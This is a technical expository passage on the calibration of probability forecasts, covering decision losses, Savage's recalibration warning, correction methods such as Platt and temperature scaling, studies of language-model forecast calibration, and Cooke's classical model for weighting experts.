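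For the rain forecaster, with an ECE of 0.1, the limits on a user's largest possible loss are 0.01 and 0.2, and the true value is 0.1. A hypothetical user could lose nearly that much. Every day this user can bet on dry weather, bet on rain or take a safe payment of 0.79. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays nothing. At a forecast of 0.2, the user bets on dry weather because the bet appears to be worth 0.80, but it is worth only 0.70. The same happens with the bet on rain at a forecast of 0.8. The user therefore earns an average of 0.70 a day, when the safe payment would have given 0.79. With a safe payment just under 0.80, the loss would be just under 0.10, and no user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose more than 0.10.

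Many users lose far less than one would expect from the ECE. In another of Hu and Wu's examples, a forecaster says 0.4 when the true rate is 0.2 and 0.6 when it is 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not makes the same choices as they would if they knew the true rates.

The difference is greatest when a forecaster uses many values. Suppose a forecaster makes 10,000 forecasts, spread evenly over 100 values from 0.01 to 1, and each value is wrong by 0.1. The ECE is then 0.1. The umbrella user's threshold is 0.5, so only errors in forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6 can affect their choice. Even if every error in that range leads to the worse choice, this user loses only about 0.02 per forecast, when a correct choice is worth 1. The rain forecaster could cause a larger loss relative to the ECE, because a single user could have thresholds close to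 both of the values the forecaster used.

### When the result applies

*Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) cautions against concluding that calibration is all anyone needs to make good decisions. The result, as usually stated, assumes that the decision-maker knows nothing about the case beyond the prediction. Someone who hears a calibrated forecast of a 20% chance of rain and also sees a black cloud overhead knows more than the forecast conveys, and may do well to adjust it.

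The past record also has to apply to the present case, since a user can know q(p) only from earlier forecasts. A forecaster who was calibrated at 0.2 last year may not be after moving to a wetter town. If the true rate there is 0.3, a user with a protection cost of 0.25 loses an average of 0.05 on each such day by trusting the forecast. A short record can also lead a user to adjust a forecast that is already right. Even if 0.2 is correct, there is a 32% chance that three or more of the next ten days with that forecast will be rainy. A user who took those ten days as proof that 0.2 meant 0.3 would start paying for protection that was not worth its cost.

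Sometimes the user's own decisions keep the record incomplete. Leonard Savage, a leading subjectivist statistician, gave an example in the last section of a 1971 paper on how to obtain people's probabilities. A Japanese commentary on that section, Sono's *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006), reprints many of its paragraphs in English. An oil company asks a geologist whether to drill. If the company doesn't drill because the geologist is pessimistic, nobody finds out whether there was oil. The company can learn how often the geologist's optimistic forecasts come true, but not whether the pessimistic ones were too low. Savage saw the same difficulty with operations that surgeons didn't perform and students a university didn't admit.

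*Calibration and the Expert Problem* considers a person who asks an expert for the probability of one particular event, and suggests that calibration cannot usefully be defined without reference to the person taking the advice. The derivation above gives some support to this view, because for a single decision q(p) has to be the user's own probability for the event after hearing the expert say p. A long record of similar cases is strong evidence about what that probability should be, but the user still has to judge whether the new case resembles the old ones. Two users who judge this differently could reasonably treat the same forecast differently.

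### Do moderate errors matter?

Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards argued in 1973 that in most real decisions, fairly large calibration errors make little difference to the expected gain, as long as the chosen option is not very far from the best one.

For a user with squared-error losses, an error of 0.1 in a probability adds 0.01 to the expected loss, and an error of 0.05 adds only 0.0025. For a user who chooses between two actions, a moderate error usually doesn't change the decision. When it does, the true rate is often close to the user's threshold, where the two actions are almost equally good.

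Lichtenstein and colleagues replied with two kinds of case. In the first, a doctor must decide whether a patient has condition A or condition B, which need different treatments. Treating for A is better if the probability of A is at least 0.4. A poorly calibrated doctor says 0.45 when the right figure is 0.35, and so chooses the wrong treatment. If the payoffs change steeply around the threshold, the patient could lose a good deal of expected utility. They cite Fryback (1974) for real medical examples of such payoffs.

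How much the patient loses depends on how serious the possible harms are. Suppose that missing condition A does 60 units of harm and giving treatment A to someone with condition B does 40, so treatment A is the better choice only when the probability of condition A is above 0.4. At a true probability of 0.35, treatment A does an expected 26 units of harm and treatment B does 21. A doctor who wrongly chooses treatment A therefore adds 5 units of expected harm, which is small compared with the 60 units from missing condition A. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards are right that this hardly matters if a unit is a day of mild discomfort, but if 60 units represent a death, 5 units are equivalent to a one-in-twelve chance of dying.

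The two sides were partly measuring different things. When the loss is averaged over users with many different thresholds, it grows with the square of the error, so moderate errors look harmless. For one user whose threshold lies between the forecast and the true probability, the loss can grow in direct proportion to the error. The lower and upper limits on the calibration decision loss differ in the same way. A weather service with millions of users can reasonably consider the average, but a patient has one threshold and needs to know whether the doctor's error crosses it.

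The other kind of case involves errors that build up through a long calculation. In 1975, Weatherwax criticised a $3 million government study of nuclear power safety. At each level of its analysis, the study described uncertain failure rates with a log-normal curve, fixed by a low and a high value meant to enclose 90% of the probability. Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed out that people tend to make such ranges much too narrow. If that happens at several levels, the errors compound, and a nuclear disaster costs so much that the expected loss could be enormous.

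This can happen even when every central estimate is right. In an invented example, a reactor has three safety systems, each with a best-guess failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Assessors say that each true rate is 90% likely to be between a third of that figure and three times that figure, when they should have said between a tenth and ten times. On a log-normal curve, the high possibilities raise the average more than the low ones reduce it, so the average failure rate is about 1.25 in 1,000 with the narrow range and about 2.7 in 1,000 with the wide one. If the three rates are uncertain independently of one another, the chance that all three systems fail together is about 2 in a billion with the narrow ranges and 19 in a billion with the wide ones, so the assessors understate the risk almost tenfold.

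This is the stronger of the two replies because it doesn't depend on a threshold being in the wrong place. It also shows that a user may not be able to tell how much miscalibration matters from the size of the error in any one judgment.

### Savage's warning

The obvious remedy for an expert's miscalibration is to adjust the expert's probabilities. Savage thought that adopting an expert's opinion as one's own was the simplest response, and sometimes the right one, but that nobody was obliged to do so. He imagined a "perfect fool", an expert who always gives a very small probability to what actually happens and to nothing else. This expert would be as useful as someone who knew everything, because a user could identify what would happen by finding the outcome that the expert considered least likely.

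Savage also considered a more ordinary expert, whom experience has shown to be too optimistic or pessimistic in some respect. A user might temper this expert's judgments, but Savage warned that if the expert comes to suspect this, "you and he may well be on the escalator to perdition". Lichtenstein and colleagues quoted the passage in 1976 as one of the practical difficulties with recalibration, which means correcting an assessor's probabilities based on their past record.

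Sono explains the escalator as a series of adjustments in which each side tries to anticipate the other. Suppose an expert says 0.7 for events that happen 60% of the time, and the user starts subtracting 0.1. The expert, who believes 0.7, notices this and says 0.8 so that the user will act on 0.7. The user notices in turn and subtracts 0.2. After a few more rounds, the expert says 1 both for events they think fairly likely and for events they think certain, so the user loses information that a simple correction could once have recovered.

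A user has reason to adjust a forecast whenever p differs from q(p), whatever the cause, even if the forecaster is honest, as the overconfident people in the laboratory experiments presumably were. A forecaster's reason to shade, or to state something other than what they believe, depends on what they stand to gain from the stated number. The expression (p − q)² applies to both, but q means something different in each case. When Brier's score is used to discourage shading, q is the forecaster's belief, and the expression gives the penalty they should expect for stating p instead. For the user, q is how often the event happens, and the expression gives the benefit of correcting the forecast. The two amounts are equal only if the forecaster's beliefs match the frequencies.

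Users therefore have no reason to adjust calibrated probabilities, but the forecaster may still have a reason to shade them. That reason may even be stronger when users take forecasts at face value, since a forecaster who wants people to carry umbrellas can then influence them more by overstating the chance of rain. A proper scoring rule can penalize shading, but Savage doubted that large payments based on experts' scores were the answer. They would make experts think harder, but could also lead them to report numbers that limit the swings in their own income. He hoped that small or purely symbolic payments, on top of an ordinary fee, would be enough.

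## Should miscalibrated probabilities be corrected after the fact?

Correcting a forecaster's probabilities usually helps if the new questions resemble those used to work out the correction, and can do harm if they don't. If rain has followed only 20% of the forecasts of 30%, a user might read the next 30% as 20%. In 1982 Dawid called this kind of correction a common suggestion, citing a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. Unlike training, recalibration requires nothing from the forecaster. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, point out that users or their advisers can apply it themselves.

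### Methods of correction

A user can replace each stated probability with how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that probability in the past. This works for a forecaster who has a long record and uses only a few different probabilities. Most methods instead fit a line or curve to the whole record, which also gives corrections for probabilities the forecaster has rarely used.

Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1975 proposal by Shuford and Brown to fit a straight line to the calibration curve by least squares and read corrected probabilities off it. For the rain forecaster whose forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 should have been 0.3 and 0.7, the corrected probability is two-thirds of the stated probability plus 1/6. This leaves 0.5 unchanged but turns 0 into 0.17 and 1 into 0.83. A straight line can also give impossible probabilities. Correcting an underconfident forecaster requires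 a line steeper than the diagonal, and a line with a slope of 1.5 through the middle of the plot turns 0.9 into 1.1.

Working with odds avoids this problem. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen, so a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9. The log-odds correction turns a stated probability p into

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \gamma \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \tau$$

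Here γ moves forecasts towards or away from one half, and τ raises or lowers all of them. If γ is one half and τ is zero, the formula halves the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. Odds of 9 become odds of 3, so 0.9 becomes 0.75. Likewise, 0.1 becomes 0.25 and 0.99 becomes about 0.91, while 0.5 doesn't change. A γ of 2 would reverse these changes. For the rain forecaster, a γ of about 0.61 gives exactly the right corrections. The corrected forecasts always stay between 0 and 1, but the formula can't correct a forecast of 0 for something that happened, because it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.

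Machine-learning researchers call much the same correction Platt scaling. John Platt designed it in 1999 for the support vector machine, a classifier whose raw output is a score rather than a probability. The analyst chooses the two constants that give the best logarithmic score on past cases.

Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities of neural networks that choose among several answers. The network computes a raw score for each answer, and the analyst divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. With two answers, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds. With three answers at 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the same temperature has the effect of taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. The most probable answer stays the same, so the network's accuracy doesn't change.

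Isotonic regression, described earlier as a way to draw a calibration curve without choosing bins, can also be used as a correction. It replaces each forecast with the fitted frequency of its group. It can fit any curve that never falls, but it needs more data than a formula with one or two constants. In the earlier example with six forecasts, it would raise a forecast of 0.7 to 1 based on just two rainy days.

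All of these methods except substituting past frequencies normally keep forecasts in their original order, so a user cannot learn from them that one day is wetter than another unless the forecaster already said so. A perfect correction can lower the Brier score by at most the miscalibration term.

### Corrected human forecasts

Individuals tend to be overconfident, but the average of many people's forecasts is often underconfident. Han and Budescu describe work by Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) on more than 2,000 forecasters in the IARPA tournament, where the best γ for combined forecasts was greater than 1, which means the forecasts needed a push towards 0 or 1. Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014) explained this partly by the fact that people who feel they lack information stay closer to one half, and averaging their forecasts doesn't undo that caution. Experts' combined forecasts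 needed less of a push.

Han and Budescu used the 2001 to 2017 rounds of the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, in which 99 experts gave probabilities that inflation, economic growth and unemployment in the euro area would fall in various ranges. They extended the log-odds formula to forecasts with several ranges. With nine ranges, the correction moves probabilities towards or away from one ninth instead of one half.

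Han and Budescu began by finding the γ that would have been best for each forecast, given what happened. This lowered the Brier score by 45% to 57% on average, depending on the indicator. But hindsight can improve almost any forecast. In early 2001 one expert put 30% on the range that turned out to contain that year's inflation rate, and the best γ was 0.62, which flattened the forecast. Another put 70% on the same range, and the best γ was 3.91, which raised it to 99%. Han and Budescu call this exercise a proof of concept and warn that it overfits.

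Their realistic test used only past data. Once the outcome of an earlier round was known, they found the best γ for the survey's average forecast in that round and applied it to the next round of forecasts at the same distance. The table shows average Brier scores before and after correction, calculated with a version of the score for ordered ranges.

| Period forecast | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
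|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

For the current year, the correction cut the score by about a third and improved 79% of the 9,667 individual forecasts. For years further ahead, it made eight of the nine average scores worse. One likely reason is that each γ was based on a single outcome, because everyone in a round was forecasting the same number. A correction for five-year forecasts also has to be based on forecasts made at least five years ago, and the economy may have changed since then.

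Besides widening or narrowing the forecasts, the formula also shifted them. Han and Budescu applied it to running totals, such as the probability that inflation would be below 2%. With nine ranges, a γ below 1 pulls these totals towards one ninth, which mostly shifts the forecast towards higher values. Part of the gain may therefore have come from correcting how high or low the experts' forecasts were overall, rather than how confident they were.

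Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, developed a correction for ranges. Their data came from a study of the danger that space debris poses to astronauts. Seven experts had estimated how many radar-tracked objects went into orbit in each of 26 years. For each year, they gave a middle value and a range, with a 5% chance that the truth was below the range and a 5% chance that it was above. The truth fell outside Expert 3's range in 18 of the 26 years, when a calibrated expert would have missed two or three.

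The correction has three unknown constants for each expert. One multiplies the middle value, and the other two stretch the distances from it to the low and high values. Clemen and Lichtendahl started with vague assumptions about these constants and used Bayes' theorem to update them on the 26 outcomes. The results suggested that Expert 3's middle values were about two and a half times too high, and that the distance up to the high value was only about an eighth of what it should have been. For the following year, Expert 3 gave a low value of 572, a middle value of 712 and a high value of 865. The correction lowered the first two to 2 and 335 and raised the high value to 1,490.

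That range is probably safe but hardly informative. The true numbers in the 26 years ran from 12 to 823, so anyone could have given a narrower range by ignoring Expert 3 and looking at the record. Clemen and Lichtendahl did not score their corrected ranges against later outcomes, so the example shows how to make such a correction but not how well it works.

They preferred a second model, which treats the seven experts as a sample from a population of similar people. It uses evidence about each expert to help correct the others, and can even correct someone with no track record. If a new expert gave 400, 450 and 500, the model would correct these to 38, 417 and 1,202. This answers the objection that corrections need a lot of data on each person, but only if the new expert resembles the seven.

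Conformal prediction is a more general way to correct ranges. In its simplest form, it calculates how much wider past ranges needed to be to contain, say, 90% of the outcomes, and widens the next range by that amount. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the target coverage holds on average if old and new cases are interchangeable, but not necessarily during rare extreme events.

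### When the questions or the forecaster change

A correction learned on one set of questions can be wrong for another, even if the same person answers both. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, point to the hard-easy effect. Suppose someone's confidence averages 70% on each of two tests, but they get 60% right on the hard one and 80% right on the easy one. A correction learned on the hard test lowers 70% to 60%. On the easy test, the same correction increases the error from 10 percentage points to 20.

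People's answers also depend on details such as whether they are asked for a probability or for odds. Kadane and Fischhoff conclude that a correction is safe only if the conditions match those in which the miscalibration appeared. They prefer to improve the original answers through quick feedback and incentives to be candid.

The rain forecaster may also learn from experience and start to say 0.3 when the true rate is 0.3. A user who still applies the old correction will then read that 0.3 as 0.37. Savage feared a worse case, in which experts notice the correction and adjust their numbers to offset it. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong counterargument, but believe most experts would prefer to be calibrated.

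Given these objections, corrected forecasts should be tested against the uncorrected ones on later questions. For example, a user of the European survey who had seen only that the correction succeeded for the current year might have applied the same method to forecasts for the year after next, and the score for growth would have risen by almost half.

### A single rule for every event breaks coherence

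Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to each of two events that can't both happen. The probability that one or the other happens is then 0.6. If a user applies a correction that turns 0.3 into 0.35 and 0.6 into 0.55, the corrected probabilities of the two events add up to 0.70, but the corrected probability that one or the other happens is 0.55.

Someone who treated all three corrected numbers as fair prices could lose money for certain. They would pay 0.35 for a bet on each event that returns 1 if it happens, and accept 0.55 for a bet on which they must pay 1 if either event happens. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses 0.15.

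In 1982, Kadane and Lichtenstein gave an early version of a theorem about corrections that depend only on the stated number, so that every event with a probability of p gets the corrected probability f(p). If the probabilities are coherent both before and after the correction, f must leave every probability unchanged. Kadane and Fischhoff give a short proof.

1. Take n events that a person considers equally likely, exactly one of which must happen. Each has a stated probability of 1/n and a corrected probability of f(1/n).
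2. The corrected probabilities must add up to 1, so n × f(1/n) = 1, and therefore f(1/n) = 1/n.
3. Now take any k of these events. The stated probability that one of them happens is k/n. The corrected probability, f(k/n), must equal the sum of the k separate ones, which is k × f(1/n) = k/n.

So f(k/n) = k/n. The argument needs enough equally likely events, which a person can always get by dividing the possible values of a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, into n equally likely ranges. Since n can be any whole number, f leaves every fraction between 0 and 1 unchanged.

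A log-odds correction can make the probabilities add up to more than 1. For example, halving the log-odds of three equally likely outcomes raises each probability from 0.333 to 0.414, for a total of 1.24.

A horse race illustrates the result. Someone who knows nothing about horses gives each of ten runners a 0.1 probability of winning. Exactly one wins, so whichever it is, events with a forecast of 0.1 happen 10% of the time. The probability that the winner is in any given group of three is then 0.3, and 36 of the 120 possible groups include the winner, so events with a forecast of 0.3 happen 30% of the time. If a tester asks about all the possible groups, this person will look perfectly calibrated. Miscalibration can show up only when the questions single out some events, such as wins by the horses with the best-known names. The right correction then depends on the kind of event as well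 as on the forecast probability.

The theorem therefore permits many useful corrections. A user who finds that a forecaster overstates the chance of rain can turn 80% for rain into 70%, and 20% for dry weather into 30%. But the user can't turn 80% into 70% for every event, including dry weather. A rule based on the number alone also can't correct the probabilities for a range that is too narrow. A person who gives the range a 50% chance of containing the truth also gives a 50% chance to the values outside it, and the first 50% should go down while the second goes up. Clemen and Lichtendahl's method avoids this problem by moving the ends of the range.

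Temperature scaling partly avoids this problem because it rescales the probabilities of a whole list of answers together so that they add up to 1. But the result depends on how the list divides the possibilities. In the earlier example, the favourite's probability fell from 0.80 to 0.59. It would have fallen only to 0.67 if the other two answers had been combined into one.

Kadane and Fischhoff also conclude that if a single rule improves all of someone's numbers and leaves them coherent, the original numbers cannot have been coherent. They may have been rough responses on a scale that looks like probability, though calibration studies rarely check whether they were. This is a serious problem for a user who has to combine many corrected numbers, as in a risk analysis, but it matters little to someone who is only deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

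### Neural networks and early language models

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues found that large image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older, smaller ones but much more overconfident. A network that already classifies its training images correctly can still improve its logarithmic score on them by becoming more confident, but its accuracy on new images may not justify that confidence. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error in most of their tests. In 2021 Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that some newer designs were both more accurate and among the best calibrated, so the 2017 finding doesn't apply to all networks.

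Early results on language models followed a similar course. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models trained only to predict text were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the format was right. Preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, made calibration worse, though changing the temperature largely repaired it. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's calibration had also worsened after this kind of training. That same year, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the confidence such models stated in words was often better calibrated than their output probabilities.

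That research used questions that already had answers. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that forecasting is different, because nobody can be certain of most future events, whereas a perfect system would be certain of every answer in a mathematics test. Good calibration on questions that already have answers is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on forecasts.

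### Language models' forecasts of real events

Language models from 2023 often forecast no better than chance and were often overconfident, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025). Lu tested 12 later models on 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. That is a large improvement, but *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cautions that a change in the overall score need not mean a change in calibration.

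Tests that measured calibration directly still found overconfidence at the end of 2025. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) put 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi to five leading models, and all five were overconfident. Their accuracy was similar, at 64% to 69%, but the worst-calibrated model had about three times the calibration error of the best. Only one model scored better than a forecaster who always gave the base rate. Extra reasoning made calibration worse, as in the version of GPT-5.2 with the most reasoning. The survey of forecasting agents reports the same pattern and attributes it to long deliberation, which raises confidence without adding evidence.

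Dai and colleagues tested several corrections on forecasts of this kind. They collected 11,355 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to those that closed between April and July 2025, then tested both methods on 1,614 that closed between August 2025 and January 2026. All the test questions closed after the models' training data ended.

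Dai and colleagues also built a method, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. This small language model takes a question and another model's forecast, and produces a curve showing how plausible each probability of the event is. The average of the curve is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. They trained it on 7,824 older questions, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. The human forecasts help because one outcome per question gives little information about the width. A narrow curve and a wide one, both averaging 0.6, fit a single yes or no equally well.

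The table gives the ECE of each model's forecasts as stated and after each correction. The last two rows cover a separate set of 3,208 Kalshi questions, to which Dai and colleagues applied the corrections without refitting them.

| Model and questions | As stated | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Beta-Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
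| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B, Kalshi | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.061 |

Every correction method reduced every model's calibration error on questions similar to those used to fit the corrections. After the best correction, Claude Sonnet 4's remaining error is close to what chance alone would produce. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 1,614 forecasts, spread evenly over ten bins, would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.025.

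Dai and colleagues found that both standard corrections made forecasts on the Kalshi questions worse, and with more than 3,000 questions the difference is too large to put down to chance. The Kalshi questions were harder, and Qwen3-32B's forecasts were on the right side of one half for only 61% of them, compared with 80% of the original test questions. Kadane and Fischhoff described the same danger in correcting people's forecasts. The Beta-Bernoulli method still helped, perhaps because it uses the question as well as the number, so it can correct two forecasts of 0.9 differently.

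For the same reason, the Beta-Bernoulli correction can improve the order of the forecasts, which the standard methods can't. Dai and colleagues measured this by the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't. For Claude Sonnet 4, that chance was 72% both before correction and after Platt scaling, and 74% after the Beta-Bernoulli correction. The Brier score fell from 0.146 to 0.129 with Platt scaling and to 0.125 with the Beta-Bernoulli correction. The human crowd's Brier score was 0.061, although its ECE of 0.055 was worse than the corrected model's. The crowd had an advantage because its Polymarket forecasts averaged prices up to the close of the market and so reflected later news.

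Instead of correcting forecasts, developers can train the model on the outcomes of past events. Dai and colleagues included a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained this way, with a proper scoring rule as the reward. On the main test, its ECE was 0.046 without any correction, less than half that of the original model. Platt scaling raised it to 0.061, so correcting forecasts that are already fairly well calibrated can make their calibration worse. On the Kalshi questions, the trained model's ECE was 0.159, compared with 0.097 for the original, and its calibration carried over no better than that produced by a correction formula.

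Training of this kind does not always produce good calibration, even on familiar questions. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, report that models trained for forecasting can be accurate yet poorly calibrated. Some researchers therefore estimate a probability from the activity inside the network instead of using the stated number. The survey of forecasting agents reports that these estimates are better calibrated than the models' stated forecasts, and that the internal activity largely settles many forecasts before the written reasoning begins. This method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems don't usually have.

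### Different corrections for different sources

In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (not the meteorologist Allan Murphy) tried to allow for differences between questions within Platt scaling. The test used 400 questions, with 791 outcomes, from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Half the questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The rest concerned data series such as stock prices, temperatures and counts of armed conflicts.

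Ordinary Platt scaling applies the same constants to everything. Murphy's hierarchical version adds an offset for each source s:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = a\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b + \delta_s$$

A penalty keeps the offsets small unless the data support them. Suppose that halving the log-odds is right for most sources, but the questions from one source are about events that almost never happen, and the model correctly gives them a probability of 0.01. Halving the log-odds would raise this to 0.09. An offset of −2.3 for that source would bring it back to 0.01.

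The correction helped some forecasts more than others. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, hierarchical scaling lowered the ECE from 0.055 to 0.043. That gain is modest, because with 791 outcomes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.035 by chance. Neither kind of Platt scaling significantly changed the overall score of Murphy's best system, which searches the web with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro and averages five attempts at each question.

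Hierarchical scaling helped most with a simpler system that did not search but received the market price or the source's base rate as a hint. It lowered that system's Brier score on the data-series questions from about 0.23 to 0.19, while ordinary Platt scaling barely changed the score. In the detailed results, the two methods tied on the best system, and the hierarchical method was very slightly worse when that system had no hints. These results don't quite support Murphy's statement that the hierarchical method did better than the ordinary one in every setting.

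The gain for the simpler system may also be larger than a user would get in practice. Murphy fitted the correction for each question to all the other questions, many of which closed on the same dates. In the October 2025 set, 95% of the questions from one source, DBnomics, resolved yes, compared with 56% of that source's questions across the whole benchmark. An offset fitted to the other DBnomics questions would reflect that unusually high rate, which someone forecasting in October could not have known.

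### The models of 2026

Ranges remain a weak point for language models, as they are for people. *QuantSightBench*, a benchmark from April 2026, asked 11 models for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value. No model's ranges contained it 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79%, followed by Grok 4 with 76% and GPT-5.4 with 75%. They did much better than the financial executives who forecast the stock market, although the questions were different.

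A correction fitted to one model may be wrong for another that forecasts about as well. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four leading models on the tournament's 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. With so few matches, the size of these differences is uncertain.

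By late 2026, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best AI forecasters equalled or beat top human performance on traditional questions, and general-purpose models were only about six months behind specialised ones. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both sources compare overall skill rather than calibration.

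A forecaster can be skilled at predicting the news and still be miscalibrated on other subjects. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), a leading model chose a set of open mathematical problems and stated the probability that it would solve each one. Its forecasts averaged 62% over 87 problems, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by saying 50% every time. Its forecasts still contained information, since a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one in 71% of comparisons.

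These forecasts look well suited to correction, because their order is useful but they are far too high. Replacing each one with the observed success rate of 10% would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.09. Dividing the odds by about 14 would have brought a typical forecast down to 10% while keeping the order. However, both figures were calculated after the outcomes were known, and nine successes are little evidence on which to base a correction. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, and even that may be too narrow, because the successes were not all independent (one argument solved two linked problems and another solved three). A stronger model might also solve many more of the problems, and dividing its odds by 14 would then make its forecasts far too low.

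## How do practitioners use calibration to decide which forecasts to trust?

Weather services check the calibration of forecasters they already employ. In some other fields, calibration tests help people decide whose forecasts to use. Risk analysts use them to decide how much weight to give each expert on a panel. Medical researchers use them to judge whether a risk model is suitable for clinical use, and intelligence organisations use them to find out whether readers can rely on their analysts' probabilities as stated.

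### Weighting experts

Risk analysts often need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level. They ask experts, who usually disagree. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed combining their answers with a method he called the classical model. The experts also answer test questions from their field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Each expert's test results determine how much weight their answers get on the real questions. Analysts have used the method for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

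For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth is below them. These values divide the scale into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Write p<sub>k</sub> for these expected shares and s<sub>k</sub> for the shares that the analyst finds over N questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the test statistic as

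$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least as large as the one observed by chance. Analysts look it up in a table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

With 20 questions, the expected numbers of true answers in the four ranges are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose that an expert's numbers are 3, 7, 7 and 3. Then

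$$T = 2\left(3\ln\tfrac{3}{1} + 7\ln\tfrac{7}{9} + 7\ln\tfrac{7}{9} + 3\ln\tfrac{3}{1}\right) \approx 6.15$$

A calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 10% of the time, so the calibration score is about 0.10.

An expert could get a high score with ranges too wide to be of any use, so the model also has an information score. If r<sub>k</sub> is the fraction of the whole scale that range k takes up, the information score for one question is

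$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

and the analyst averages it over the questions. It is high when an expert packs most of the probability into a small part of the scale. Each expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score.

Three hypothetical experts answer the same 20 questions about percentages. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three values for every question.

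| Expert | Values given | True answers in each range | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 65% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 35% |
| C | 45, 50, 55 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 1.76 | 0.07% |

Expert B's ranges are a third as wide as A's, which makes up for much of the difference in calibration. Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because half of the true answers fell outside them. The calibration score can vary a thousandfold across a panel, much more than the information score does.

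Analysts usually also choose a cut-off and ignore experts who score below it on calibration. They score the combined forecast as if it came from another expert, and pick the cut-off that gives it the highest product of the two scores. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits this rule to Simon French and notes that some practitioners prefer a cut-off low enough to give every expert some weight.

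The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, not of the ends of their ranges. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the ends produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts thought very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both of the original ranges likely.

### What the calibration score can distinguish

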